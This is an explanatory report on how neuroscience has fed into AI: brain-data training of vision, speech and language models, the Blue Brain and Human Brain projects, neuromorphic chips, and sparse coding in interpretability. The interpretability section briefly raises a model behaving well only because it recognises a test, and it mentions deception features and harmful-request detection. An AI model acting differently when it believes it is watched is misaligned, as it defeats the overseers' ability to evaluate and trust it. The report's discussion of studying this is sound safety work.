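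The main alternative is linear prediction, in which researchers predict the recorded activity of each neuron, or each small block of tissue in a brain scan, from a weighted sum of the network's units. They choose the weights using part of the recordings and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect.

*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) uses similarity matrices rather than linear prediction because linear prediction is an easier criterion to satisfy. Linear prediction estimates each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations. The weights can compensate for large changes inside the network, so two quite different networks may predict the same neurons equally well.

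Neither measure distinguishes well between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applied both measures to a wide range of vision models and to scans of the human visual cortex. The best models scored about the same, even though they differed in design, training data and training goal. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a network works inside.

### The MICrONS programme

In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, committed $100 million to Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme to map a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex and use the findings to improve machine-learning algorithms, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Intelligence analysts may have only one picture of an object or a record of one cyber attack, so the programme's manager, Jacob Vogelstein,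 wanted software that could generalise from a single example.

IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, an early description of the programme, said MICrONS would "revolutionize machine learning". Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015) reported that IARPA wanted "human-like proficiency" at tasks such as one-shot learning, in which a program learns to recognise a kind of object from a single example. Although MICrONS was part of the BRAIN Initiative, it was intended to apply neuroscience to machine learning, not to medicine.

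Vogelstein argued that turning a theory of how the brain computes into a working program involves millions of choices that the theory leaves open. Engineers had been guessing at those choices, and he hoped to base them on brain data instead. The mathematician David Mumford, who was not involved, praised the plan to collect the data but told Scientific American that transferring the findings to artificial networks was "a little more far out".

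The data collection succeeded. One of the three teams, from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton, published a dataset in April 2025 that records both the activity and the wiring of a piece of mouse visual cortex. In 1979 Francis Crick had given almost exactly this dataset as an example of something it was no use asking for. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how the team scanned one mouse 14 times while it watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly clips from films, sports and computer-generated scenes. They then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days, watching the machine in shifts around the clock. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices and produced two petabytes of data.

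The team also built an artificial network that predicts how the mouse's neurons respond to a video. Each scan provided only about 42 minutes of suitable training data, so they first trained the central part of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze that part and fitted the rest to the new animal. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that this raised the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76, depending on the scan. These correlations are adjusted for noise in the recordings, so the highest possible value is 1. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns that were not in its training videos. Neuroscientists can now use it for experiments that are no longer possible on the mouse itself.

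This is a gain for neuroscience, which took from AI the idea of training a model once on a lot of data and then adapting it. Machine learning gained much less. IARPA's later account, *MICrONS*, reports that in a mid-2019 proof of concept, an algorithm informed by neuroscience outperformed the state of the art. By the end of the project, the teams had also delivered pattern-recognition software that coped better with noisy images.

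Meanwhile, AI companies moved closer to IARPA's original goal using a different method. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which could sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples of them. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million captioned images and no brain data.

### Mouse recordings and noisy images

Li and colleagues, an IARPA-funded group that included members of the Baylor team, reported the best-documented result for machine learning. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times and the rest once.

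A mouse's response to the same photograph varies a great deal, partly because the animal moves its eyes or starts to run. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, with the mouse's running speed and pupil size as extra inputs, and built the similarity matrix from these predictions instead of the raw recordings. For photographs that the mice saw repeatedly, the predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with the averages over many viewings, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single viewings.

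Next they trained an 18-layer convolutional network to sort small greyscale pictures into ten classes. At each step the network also processed pairs of the mouse photographs, with this penalty for each pair:

L_brain = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

S is the similarity of the two responses, and arctanh is a function that stretches out differences near 1 and −1. If S is 0.6 in the brain and 0.2 in the network, the penalty is (0.693 − 0.203)² = 0.24. Raising the network's similarity to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.02.

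The mouse data made the network much better at classifying pictures with random noise. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the brain term. But the brain term also made the network slightly worse on clean pictures and roughly doubled its training time.

Li and colleagues also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker calculates a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. The table shows the smallest change that fooled each network on a typical picture, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

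| Second term in training | Largest change to any pixel | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Similarities from another image network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Training on mouse data helped, but much less than adversarial training, an existing method that adds attacked images with the correct labels to the training set. Adversarial training reached 0.029 on the first measure, more than eight times the result with mouse data. It needs no brain recordings, but Li and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against types of attack not used in training.

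The 2019 experiment also did without the wiring map, which took years more to finish. It used only recordings of activity.

### Brain content or extra regularisation?

Regularisation is anything in training, such as dropout, that discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. Adding a second training goal can have the same effect, even if the goal is meaningless, because it leaves the network less freedom to memorise. So if training on brain data improves a network, the gain may come from regularisation rather than from anything specific to brains.

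Scrambling the data is a good test because it keeps the same numbers but breaks the link between the images and the brain's responses. Scrambled similarities gave 0.0005 of the 0.0009 improvement on the first measure in the table and half of the improvement on the second. About half of the protection against attacks therefore came from extra regularisation, and the rest came from the real mouse data.

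Some of that remainder may not come from the mouse either. When Li and colleagues used the raw recordings instead of the predictions, they did not see the same improvement in robustness to noise. They think the raw recordings were too noisy, which is plausible. But the predictions came from a small, heavily regularised convolutional network, so the image network may have learned some of that network's properties as well as those of the mouse's brain.

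*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) describes image networks trained with recordings from anaesthetised monkeys, covering roughly a hundred neurons in each animal's primary visual cortex. Scrambled data improved accuracy as much as real data did, to within 0.4%, but networks trained on the real data were more robust to attack. Extra regularisation can explain the gain in accuracy in that experiment, but not all of the gain in robustness.

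### Monkeys and the late stages of vision

The primary visual cortex mostly detects simple features such as edges. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) focused on the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing whose activity predicts very accurately which objects a primate will recognise. They used electrodes to record IT activity in six macaques, then adjusted existing image networks so that activity in their late layers matched the recordings, while keeping the networks accurate at naming objects.

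Researchers tested how closely the networks matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys whose recordings they had not used in training. The more closely a network resembled the IT cortex, the more its mistakes on individual images resembled people's and the better it withstood adversarial attacks. These gains carried over to images of a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the monkey data.

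That failure matters because the main reason to copy a brain is to get its ability to deal with new things. The networks seem to have learned how monkeys represent particular categories, since the gains from learning a general principle of primate vision should have extended to new objects. The larger sets of recordings that Dapello and colleagues call for might help, but only if they cover far more kinds of object.

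A network can also be robust without becoming more like a brain. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a test in which researchers designed adversarial images for neurons in the monkey IT cortex. It suggests that adversarially trained networks may already resist small changes to images as well as those neurons do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine of these robust networks with recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, including IT, and found them no closer to the brain than ordinary networks. They had also become less like ordinary networks.

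The link between brain similarity and robustness may depend on which kind of similarity researchers measure. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on many tests of similarity to brains and human behaviour, and concluded that different kinds of similarity relate to robustness in different ways. Larger networks with more training data kept getting closer to human behaviour across more than 600 vision models, but their match with the primate visual cortex levelled off at about half of a perfect score. Making networks bigger probably won't produce a closer match with the brain, though developers may not need one, since behaviour kept becoming more human-like without it.

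### Speech and language models

Human studies mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. A scanner takes an image of the whole brain about every two seconds and divides it into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used brain scans of eight people listening to 27 stories from a radio show, 6.4 hours for each person. They started with three existing speech models, Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the sound-processing part of OpenAI's Whisper, each with about 90 million weights. These models are good at the sounds of words but weak on meaning. For each listener, they trained a separate copy of each model to predict that person's scans from the audio. The scans were the only training target at this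 stage.

Brain-tuning, which trains speech models on brain recordings, improved Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT's match with brain regions that process language by about 30%, but did not significantly improve Whisper's. It did not improve any model's match with the primary auditory cortex. All three models got better at recognising speech, identifying words and several other tasks. One model got slightly better at recognising emotion and two got slightly worse, perhaps because emotion depends more on tone of voice than on meaning.

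The controls were more thorough than in most of the vision studies:

- Scrambled scans did not improve performance, so extra regularisation does not explain the gains.
- More training on the same audio, without scans, left the models about as good as before.
- Training the models to imitate a larger speech model usually helped less than the scans did.
- Training them to imitate a text model helped on two tasks, the same two on which the scans helped most.

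The last control suggests that the scans supplied information about meaning, which a text model can also supply. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tested this with more data. They tuned a single model on brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The model could then predict a new person's brain activity with a fifth of the usual scanning, and its match with the brain rose by up to 50%. This is useful to neuroscientists, who often have little data on each person.

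The result was less impressive for AI. On the two tasks tested, the gains from brain recordings grew with the amount of data until they equalled, but did not clearly exceed, those from imitating Llama 2, a text model that anyone can download. The recordings therefore contained useful information, but a developer could get the same benefit without a brain scanner.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did the opposite and made language models less like the brain. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and scans of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book or stories from the same radio show. They added a layer that learned to predict the scans, but reversed its training signal before it reached the rest of the model, so that the model learned to remove information about brain activity. They also kept training the model on word prediction so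 that it would not lose its language ability. A control version was trained the same way, but with the scans in the wrong order.

Across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall than the controls. The difference was statistically significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other.

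This result is weaker evidence for the benefits of copying brains than it first appears. A scan of someone reading reflects what the words mean and how they fit together, so a model trained to remove everything related to the scan probably loses some of its knowledge of language too. That loss would make it perform worse even if it had never processed language anything like a brain does.

Merlin and Toneva's other experiment is more relevant to AI developers. They tuned models towards the scans, and the tuned models beat the controls in every setting. But the original models, which had no extra training, beat the tuned ones in some settings. The scores count how often one model significantly outperformed another, not by how much, so the practical value of the gains is hard to judge.

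### Hours of recordings and trillions of words

These experiments use a tiny amount of brain data compared with the data used to train the models. Llama's developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model | Original training data | Brain recordings per person | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT | 960 hours of audio | 6.4 hours | 150 to 1 |
| Whisper | 680,000 hours of audio | 6.4 hours | 100,000 to 1 |
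| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | up to 9 trillion tokens | one book chapter, about 5,000 words | over 1 billion to 1 |

The comparison slightly understates the amount of data in the recordings, because each scan contains many measurements. After discarding the noisiest voxels, Moussa and colleagues had at least 30,000 voxels for each person and more than 11,000 scans, or over 300 million numbers. But neighbouring voxels and successive scans are similar, and much of the rest is noise. Even so, less than 1% extra data improved two of the speech models on several tasks.

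Brain data is also hard to scale up. Developers can collect text that people have already written, but every hour of fMRI needs an expensive scanner, trained staff and someone willing to lie still. Combining recordings from several people helps. When Moussa and Toneva added recordings from more hours of stories, the model trained on three people kept getting better at predicting brain activity in new people, while models trained on one person levelled off.

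No leading AI company is known to train its main models on brain recordings, and those models would probably be the same today without these experiments. Much of the continuing interest is in safety and reliability. For example, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists training on brain data among the ways neuroscience might make AI safer.

Brain implants are another source of data. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find out where their seizures start, and some patients volunteer for experiments while in hospital. In 2024 researchers released 43 hours of recordings from ten such patients, made as they watched films. Implanted electrodes track activity millisecond by millisecond, which fMRI cannot do, but they cover only the places where doctors needed them. Researchers have used implant recordings mainly to compare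 language models with brains and to turn paralysed people's attempted speech into text, and much less to improve general AI models.

A project at Stanford University aims to get similar detail without surgery. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each on a different area of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions that test their memory and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner and wearable magnetic sensors record their brain activity in turn. The scanner locates the activity to within about a millimetre, and the sensors time it to within about a millisecond.

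The team will train a model to reproduce both kinds of recording as well as people's behaviour. They hope it will reveal finer detail than either instrument can measure, close to what implants provide, though this is still a hypothesis. They also plan to measure how the model's accuracy improves as the data grows, which should give a better idea of how much more scanning would help. They plan to share the data and models freely with researchers. The project's stated goals are to understand the brain and improve the treatment of brain disorders, so any benefit to AI would be a side effect.

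## Brain simulation projects and brain-like chips

Some neuroscientists have tried to simulate the brain's circuits neuron by neuron. The best-known attempts, the Blue Brain Project and the European Union's Human Brain Project, aimed mainly to understand the brain and treat its disorders. Neither produced software that leading AI developers use. But the Human Brain Project also paid for work on brain-like chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons. Supporters of these chips think they could run AI on far less power.

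### Two attempts to simulate a brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed models of rat and mouse brains. The Swiss government paid for most of it, at roughly 20 million francs a year for much of its duration. The project's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex.

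The model reproduced several kinds of activity measured in real tissue. But the team had data on only a small share of the connections and used rules to estimate the rest. The simulated tissue also didn't perform any task, such as recognising an object, and many neuroscientists doubted that more detail would explain how a brain performs such tasks. The project ended in December 2024.

Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, and said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. He also argued that drugs for mental disorders were "largely empirical" and that a simulation could lead to better ones, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. The project expected €1 billion but received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to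 Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut much of its research on how the brain thinks and perceives, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and eventually several hundred, signed an open letter criticising the project's management and scientific direction. In 2015 its board replaced the committee with a larger body.

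The Human Brain Project never simulated a whole human brain, but it produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools. It also developed personalised brain models to help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start, and a French trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test them.

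Critics thought this was too little for the money. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left the project after signing the letter, told Scientific American that he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough in ten years. Yves Frégnac, who stayed, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, was more sympathetic and defended gathering data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

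The Human Brain Project's original proposal included computers that learn like a brain, so the project was partly intended to apply neuroscience to computing. The proposal did not mention AI, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's report for the European Commission. Work on brain-inspired AI came later, and the panel called it "quite fragmented", with little direct impact. The panel was much more positive about two computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS.

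### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed brain network. Learning can take hours or days, so it is impractical to study in these simulations. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS address this problem in different ways.

Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester built SpiNNaker from small processors of a kind common in mobile phones, and by 2018 the machine had a million of them. It updates its simulated neurons every millisecond, which lets it run in real time. Furber said in a podcast from Arm, which designed the processors, that his group built the machine for realistic models of brain function.

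BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, imitates neurons with analogue circuits instead of calculating what they would do. The circuits' voltages rise and fall like a neuron's electric charge, but about 10,000 times faster than in a brain, so a day of brain activity takes about nine seconds. However, researchers can't change a physical circuit as freely as a program.

Both machines grew out of earlier projects. The Human Brain Project paid for the software that let outside researchers use them and supported a second generation of each. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a standard model of a small cortical circuit in real time, but Pipa and colleagues note that groups using supercomputers and graphics processors (GPUs) later matched it with newer technology.

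SpiNNcloud, a company from Dresden, now sells SpiNNaker2. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories in the US installed a machine with about 175,000 processor cores, and SpiNNcloud announced that it had sold Leipzig University one with more than 650,000 cores for drug research. SpiNNaker2 also has circuits for the arithmetic of ordinary artificial neural networks, so its customers don't have to use spikes.

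### How a spiking neuron works

The usual model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The neuron adds up its input, loses some of the total at each step, and fires if the total reaches a threshold:

v(next) = λ · v − θ · s + x

Here v is the neuron's charge, λ (lambda) is the fraction of the charge that remains after each step, θ (theta) is the threshold and x is the new input. The spike s is 1 if v has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise, so firing lowers v by θ.

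Suppose λ is 0.8, θ is 1, and the neuron receives an input of 0.4 at every step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Spike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron fires every fourth step. If the input is only 0.15, the charge levels off at 0.75, where the leak cancels the input, and the neuron never fires.

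### When spikes save energy

In an ordinary artificial network, a chip normally multiplies every input by its weight, even if the input is close to zero. In a spiking network, a neuron that doesn't fire creates no work for the neurons it connects to. Oliver Rhodes, a Manchester researcher interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), explains that his group's systems put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. They also store data close to where the processors use it, which saves the energy needed to move it to and from separate memory chips.

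A rough estimate of the power such a chip needs is:

power = neurons × spikes per second × synapses per neuron × energy per synaptic event

IBM tested its TrueNorth chip with a network of about 1 million neurons that each fired 20 times a second and had 128 active synapses. That makes 2.56 billion synaptic events a second. At 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, these events use about 0.07 watts. If the neurons fired a tenth as often, this calculation would give 0.007 watts. The chip would actually use more, because it needs some power to keep its circuits on even when no neurons fire.

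The energy saving disappears if most neurons are active. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) put the energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result at 0.23 picojoules. A spike needs no multiplication, because the chip only adds the weight of the connection, which uses about 0.03 picojoules. But a single spike carries little information, so a spiking network may need many time steps to convey one number (the table assumes 16).

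| Steps with a spike | Spikes per number | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.048 | 79% less |
| 25% | 4 | 0.12 | 48% less |
| 50% | 8 | 0.24 | 4% more |
| 90% | 14.4 | 0.43 | 88% more |

With these figures, spikes save energy only if each number takes fewer than about eight of them.

### TrueNorth and Loihi

TrueNorth came out of SyNAPSE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA to build brain-like computers. It was therefore a deliberate attempt to apply ideas from neuroscience to computing, as was Intel's Loihi.

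| System | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million |
| Loihi | 2018 | 131,000 | 130 million |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | 1 million | 120 million |
| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion |

In 2016 IBM's researchers reported that their TrueNorth chip could run convolutional networks on eight image and sound datasets. It classified 1,200 to 2,600 inputs a second while using 0.025 to 0.275 watts, with accuracy close to the best at the time. The tasks were small, such as sorting tiny pictures into ten classes.

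Loihi's results depend heavily on the task and on the competing chip. In one test, a small network that recognised a spoken phrase used about 100 times less energy on Loihi than on a GPU, but only about five times less than on a chip designed for AI in small devices. The GPU was at a disadvantage because it processed one recording at a time, and GPUs are most efficient with large batches. In its own 2021 survey of results, Intel concluded that ordinary deep networks gained little or nothing from Loihi. The large gains came from networks that rely on feedback loops or the exact timing of spikes, for example to solve certain optimisation problems.

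Hala Point, the largest system, uses up to 2,600 watts. Per neuron, that is about 10,000 times as much power as a human brain, which runs on 20 watts, though Hala Point can run faster than a brain.

Both companies have since moved away from simple spikes. A spike on Loihi 2 can carry a whole number, and IBM's next chip, NorthPole (2023), has no spikes at all. Modha (2025), in *EE Times Interview by Sunny Bains*, presents SyNAPSE, TrueNorth and NorthPole as a single line of development, and NorthPole does still keep its memory beside its processors. On a standard image recognition task, it handled 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU manufactured with similar technology. This suggests that much of the benefit of brain-like chips comes from keeping memory close to the processors and doesn't require spikes.

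### Spiking language models

Pan and colleagues, led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the best-known spiking language models. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 150 billion more tokens. They also replaced its attention layers, which let each token draw on all the earlier ones, with versions that need less computation. They then converted the numbers that pass between layers into spike counts, which lowered the model's average test score slightly, from 70.0% to 68.8%.

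The model used an average of 1.13 spikes per number, which comes to 0.034 picojoules, or 85% less energy than 8-bit arithmetic. But the team never ran it on a spiking chip. They trained it on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, where the spikes exist only as whole numbers. The 85% figure also excludes the energy used by the circuits that detect and route spikes. The team warns that real memory chips fetch data in blocks, so a chip may still load the weights of neurons that did not spike.

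The team claims that the model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times faster than Qwen2.5. The spikes don't contribute to this speedup. In a test on a smaller model with a 128,000-token prompt, the more efficient attention cut the wait from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, and the spikes made no difference.

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic estimate in *SpikingBrain2.0*. They designed a circuit for spike-based arithmetic and simulated it down to its logic gates. In the simulation it used 317 milliwatts, 47% less than the 593 used by an ordinary 8-bit circuit. Their model, which has 5 billion weights, kept most of the general knowledge of the Qwen3 model it came from but lost much of its ability in difficult mathematics. On a 2025 US mathematics contest it scored 23%, or 43% after extra training, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 73%.

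In 2025 a team that included Intel staff adapted a small language model, with 370 million weights, and ran it on Loihi 2, a brain-like chip. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small GPU and used half the energy. No leading AI system is known to have been trained or to run on brain-like chips.

### Obstacles and replies

Spiking networks are hard to train because backpropagation uses the rate at which the error changes when a weight changes slightly. In the earlier example, raising the input from 0.15 to 0.16 still produces no spikes, so the calculated rate is zero and backpropagation can't use it to adjust the weights. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, and the rate is undefined.

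The usual way to train a spiking network directly is to keep the spikes when running it but, on the backward pass, treat the output as if it rose smoothly. This works for small networks. In large ones, the gradual leak of each neuron's stored charge makes training slow, because each step depends on the one before, whereas GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once. Pan's team avoided this by removing the leak and converting a model that others had already trained.

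In The Transmitter's podcast episode *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici of the University of Bern argues that brain-like hardware can run both AI and brain simulations faster and with less power. His group also works on how to train such hardware. The show notes (Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast, *On neuromorphic computing*) list a 2025 paper on how a physical network could do the job of backpropagation using only signals available at each neuron. If that works at scale, a chip could learn without a GPU, but nobody has trained a large language model this way.

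Another paper on the list, from 2019, describes a prototype BrainScaleS chip that learned a simple version of the video game Pong. The chip used about a thousandth of the energy that an ordinary processor needed to simulate the same spiking network. This is good evidence for using the chip to simulate brains but weaker evidence for using it in AI, because an AI engineer with an ordinary processor would choose a network without spikes.

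GPUs also keep improving, so brain-like chips have to beat a better competitor with each new GPU generation. GPUs have adopted low-precision arithmetic, which saves energy without spikes. SpikingBrain2.0 itself has a version for Nvidia GPUs that uses 8-bit numbers and, on one long prompt, started answering 2.5 times sooner than the full-precision version.

GPUs also have far more software than brain-like chips. Furber said at a panel in Manchester in February 2026 that "the biggest deal of all is building the software stack", according to EE Times's transcript. Rhodes acknowledges that the brain-like hardware restricts which algorithms can run on it, and his group designs new ones to fit.

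Another common complaint is that the chips lack a commercially important use. In a discussion after the panel, Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University said he was "sick and tired" of hearing this and pointed to demonstrations in health and vision. His examples show that the chips have uses, but not that they suit large language models, which keep many units busy and serve many users at once.

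Large models can also save energy without spikes, by leaving parts of the network idle. The largest SpikingBrain model uses only 12 billion of its 76 billion weights for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Many ordinary language models do the same on GPUs. Putting memory next to processors saves energy on any chip, so chip designers had reason to do it without copying the brain. AI in 2026 would therefore probably be much the same without Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project or brain-like chips. These chips have better prospects in battery-powered sensors and robots, where input arrives in bursts and the hardware can sleep in between.

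## Neuroscience methods for looking inside AI models

Training sets an AI model's weights automatically, so even its developers don't know how it arrives at most of its answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a model. Many researchers work on it for safety reasons, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. A method that reveals this does little to improve the model's mathematics or programming, so applying neuroscience methods to AI helps people oversee it more than it makes AI more capable.

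Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and interpretability researchers have borrowed several of their methods. The most influential began as a theory of why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

### Sparse coding

Hubel and Wiesel had described what simple cells respond to, but not why. Researchers later suggested that the cells suit the structure of natural scenes. A few items from a long list, such as "an edge here at this angle", may be enough to describe any small patch of a scene. A brain that described scenes this way would have a sparse code, in which only a few cells are active at once.

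In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether this idea could account for simple cells. Their program rebuilt each image patch as a weighted sum of small patterns of light and dark:

rebuilt patch = *a*₁φ₁ + *a*₂φ₂ + *a*₃φ₃ + …

The patterns φ (phi) are the same for every patch, while the activities *a* change from one patch to the next. The program looked for the patterns and activities that minimised

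E = Σ (patch − rebuilt patch)² + λ Σ S(*a*ᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the pixels. The second term penalizes activity, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including the absolute value, and got similar results. All of them penalize strong activity in a few patterns less than weaker activity spread across many.

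For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and found the best activities. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly to reduce E. Olshausen and Field first tested the program on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered those components. They then gave it about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest.

Most of the 192 patterns became short edges or bars, each at one place, one angle and one scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. But the average pattern was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, did worse, producing patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble any known receptive field. The sparse code did not explain complex cells, or why some simple cells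 prefer one direction of movement.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then examined codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Such a set can rebuild the same image in many ways, and the sparsity penalty selects one that uses few patterns. Interpretability researchers later needed codes of this kind. The US National Institute of Mental Health had funded the 1996 work, so its use in interpretability was a spillover from that funding.

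### From image patches to language models

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction, a pattern of activity across many units. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

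A sparse autoencoder is a separate artificial network that tries to recover these directions:

1. An encoder takes *x*, the list of numbers at one point in the language model, and turns it into a much longer list *z*, often 16 to 64 times as long. Each number in *z* is the activity of one "feature", and most of them are zero.
2. A decoder rebuilds the original list by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its activity: *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, plus a constant.
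3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|.

This is the 1996 objective with the absolute value as the penalty and a model's internal activity in place of pixels. The main difference is that the encoder calculates the activities in one step, whereas Olshausen and Field's program had to search for them for every patch. Researchers then try to name each feature by reading the text passages that activate it most strongly.

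Suppose a language model has only two units, and a sparse autoencoder has learned three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). When the model processes a contract, the units' activity is (3, 4). The table compares ways to rebuild that activity from the features when λ is 0.1.

| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
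| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B at 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows both rebuild the activity perfectly, but C does it alone and with a smaller penalty. If C is also active for leases and court rulings but not for recipes, a researcher might label it "legal text". The penalty also pulls C slightly below its true value of 5, because the total is lowest when C is 4.95. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead.

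The link to vision research is well documented. In 2021 Olshausen himself, with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun, used sparse coding to split a language model's activity into components. In 2023 one of the first groups to train sparse autoencoders on language models cited the 1997 paper as a source of the technique.

Even so, AI researchers would probably have found the method without research on the visual cortex, perhaps a year or two later. Statisticians published a popular technique with the same absolute-value penalty in 1996, and Olshausen and Field listed several other learning algorithms that they thought could produce similar results.

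### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The first studies, in 2023, used small models and found features for subjects such as DNA sequences and legal terminology (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. The largest of its three autoencoders had about 34 million features, and typically fewer than 300 of these were active for any one token.

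One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This experiment is stronger evidence than a list of matching passages because it shows that the feature affected what the model wrote. Other features responded to security flaws in computer code, to flattery and to deception.

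However, the autoencoders left up to about a third of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and roughly two-thirds of the 34 million features never became active in a large sample of text.

### Harder tests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful job better than simpler tools. The job was detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that is trained on labelled examples to recognise one concept.

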